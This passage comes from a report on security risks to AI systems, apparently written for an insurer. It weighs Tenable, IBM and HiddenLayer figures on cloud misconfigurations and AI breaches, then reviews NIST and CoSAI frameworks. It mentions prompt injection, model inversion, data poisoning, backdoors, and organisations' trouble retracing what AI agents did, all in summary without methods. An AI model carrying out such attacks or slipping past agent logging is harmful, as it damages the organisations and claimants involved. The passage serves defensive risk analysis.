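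Other figures in the table may sound worse than they are. A bucket that doesn't explicitly block public access is not necessarily public. Counting organisations with "at least one" problem also makes large ones look bad. If one notebook in ten allowed root access, a company with 20 notebooks would have an 88% chance of owning at least one of them.

The 2026 report found that 70% of organisations use at least one outside package for AI or for connecting models to tools, a figure unrelated to the previous year's 70%. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 52% of non-human identities, such as service accounts and AI agents, have critical excessive permissions, compared with 37% of human ones. A caption in the same post gives 37% as the share of those overprivileged non-human identities that are inactive. Both could be true, but the comparison with human users needs checking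 before anyone relies on it. The post also reports that 73% of SageMaker roles were inactive. An insurer could easily delete such roles, which would prevent an intruder from using them.

Tenable sells products that find and rank these weaknesses, and its sample comes from systems it can observe, not from a random selection of companies. The percentages could be too high or too low for cloud users in general. More importantly, they count exposures, which an intruder could exploit but may not have.

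### What the incident data counts

The most useful counts of actual attacks come from a yearly study that the Ponemon Institute conducts for IBM. Among breached organisations, the share reporting an incident involving AI models or applications rose from 13% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The 2026 study covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). That title refers to attackers using AI as a tool, which is separate from incidents involving an organisation's AI models or applications.

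Every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach, so the 21% does not apply to companies in general. Part of the rise may come from more companies using AI.

The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins and cloud misconfigurations, at 27% each. Together they account for at most 54% of cases, since some organisations may have named both. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many AI breaches came from weaknesses in the affected companies' wider systems rather than from a particular model. Open-source models and models from outside vendors had similar incident rates, which fits that conclusion.

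IBM also reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI incident lacked proper access controls on their AI systems, while 40% of all the organisations had such controls. If both figures refer to the same controls, they allow a rough comparison:

- 21% of 602 is about 126 organisations with an AI incident, of which about 116 lacked controls and 10 had them.
- About 361 organisations in the whole sample lacked controls, so 116 ÷ 361, or 32%, of these had an incident.
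- About 241 organisations had controls, so 10 ÷ 241, or 4%, of these had one.

Companies with access controls may also be more careful in other ways, and a company may discover that its controls were inadequate only after a breach. Still, an eightfold gap is hard to dismiss, and security teams already know how to install these controls.

The study also contains the best evidence for the opposite view, that attacks on AI differ from ordinary breaches. The costliest AI incidents were model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, and prompt injection. They cost an average of $6.07 million and $5.89 million respectively, compared with $4.99 million for the average breach. These averages may rest on few cases, because all types of AI incident together involved at most about 126 organisations. IBM says that such attacks "undermine how AI models reason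 and respond", and that repair therefore has to go beyond technical recovery (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). IBM also sells security products, and both conclusions give customers a reason to buy them.

HiddenLayer (2026) specialises in protecting AI, so it stands to gain from showing that AI attacks are special. Yet in its survey of 250 IT and security leaders, the most cited source of AI breaches was malware hidden in public model and code repositories, at 35%. Such counts miss many breaches, since 31% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered an AI breach in the past year and 53% admitted withholding breach reports.

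Larger public collections of incidents do not fill the gap. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 separate incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). But it includes failures, misuse and harms of every kind, so a chatbot's bad advice can count even if nobody attacked the chatbot. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI companies handle reported flaws, could link 320 of these incidents to 47 vendors, but not all of the 320 were attacks.

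All these counts are also skewed towards the ordinary explanation because ordinary faults are easier to detect. A company can find an open storage bucket by checking its settings, but a well-made backdoor may never lead to an incident report. Investigators may also lack the records they need to identify a cause. In a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, 40% of organisations had at some point been unable to reconstruct what an AI agent did, and 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities (Pogorelec, 2026, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*).

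The evidence suggests that known attackers get into AI systems the same way they get into other cloud systems. There is much less evidence about what happens afterwards, where the difference between the two matters more. An intruder with a stolen password can poison the insurer's training data, and changing the password will not repair the model. The insurer should block the ordinary ways in first, since they are common and it knows how to block them, but it cannot assume that this will undo harm already done.

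### What official frameworks add

NIST is building its AI guidance on its existing security guidance. Its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft known as the Cyber AI Profile, applies the framework to AI. It gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 and adds advice on AI. According to Mondaq, the draft uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" where AI changes nothing.

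Most of the additions extend a familiar control to a new kind of asset. An organisation that keeps a list of its servers and databases should also list its models, agents, datasets, keys and the permissions of any built-in AI. It should map how data moves through an AI system from end to end, and check the origin and integrity of training and input data as rigorously as it checks software and hardware. Risk assessments should cover data poisoning and misleading inputs. A named person should be responsible for an AI system's actions. Checking the origin of data would help the insurer find 50 invented claims, whereas an ordinary access review might only show that a handler's account had uploaded them.

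The latest version of NIST's profile is still the preliminary draft of December 16, 2025. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on it, according to its *Topics for Community Discussion* (2026), and held three working sessions in April and May 2026. The comments are still listed as under review on NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which was renamed to use the Trump administration's term for AI.

NIST's control overlays are meant to be more detailed. They adapt SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to particular uses and to parts such as training data, model weights and configuration settings. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists five planned overlays, which cover assistants based on language models, predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST renamed the project on October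 20, 2026, but its newest draft text is an outline from January for predictive AI. That outline could help with a model that scores claims for fraud. The insurer's assistant belongs under a different overlay, which has no published draft yet.

The cloud industry has concentrated on who must do the security work. Version 1.0 of CoSAI's framework clarifies who must fix a faulty part, including the data and the base model. It helps less when parts that look harmless cause a problem together, as in the framework's own chatbot example, where four parties had duties.

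NIST goes furthest towards accepting that AI risks differ from ordinary security risks in its plans for incident response. MeriTalk reports NIST's warning that procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. NIST is considering a guide in two parts, one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would cover an assistant that harms a claimant even if nobody has broken into the system.
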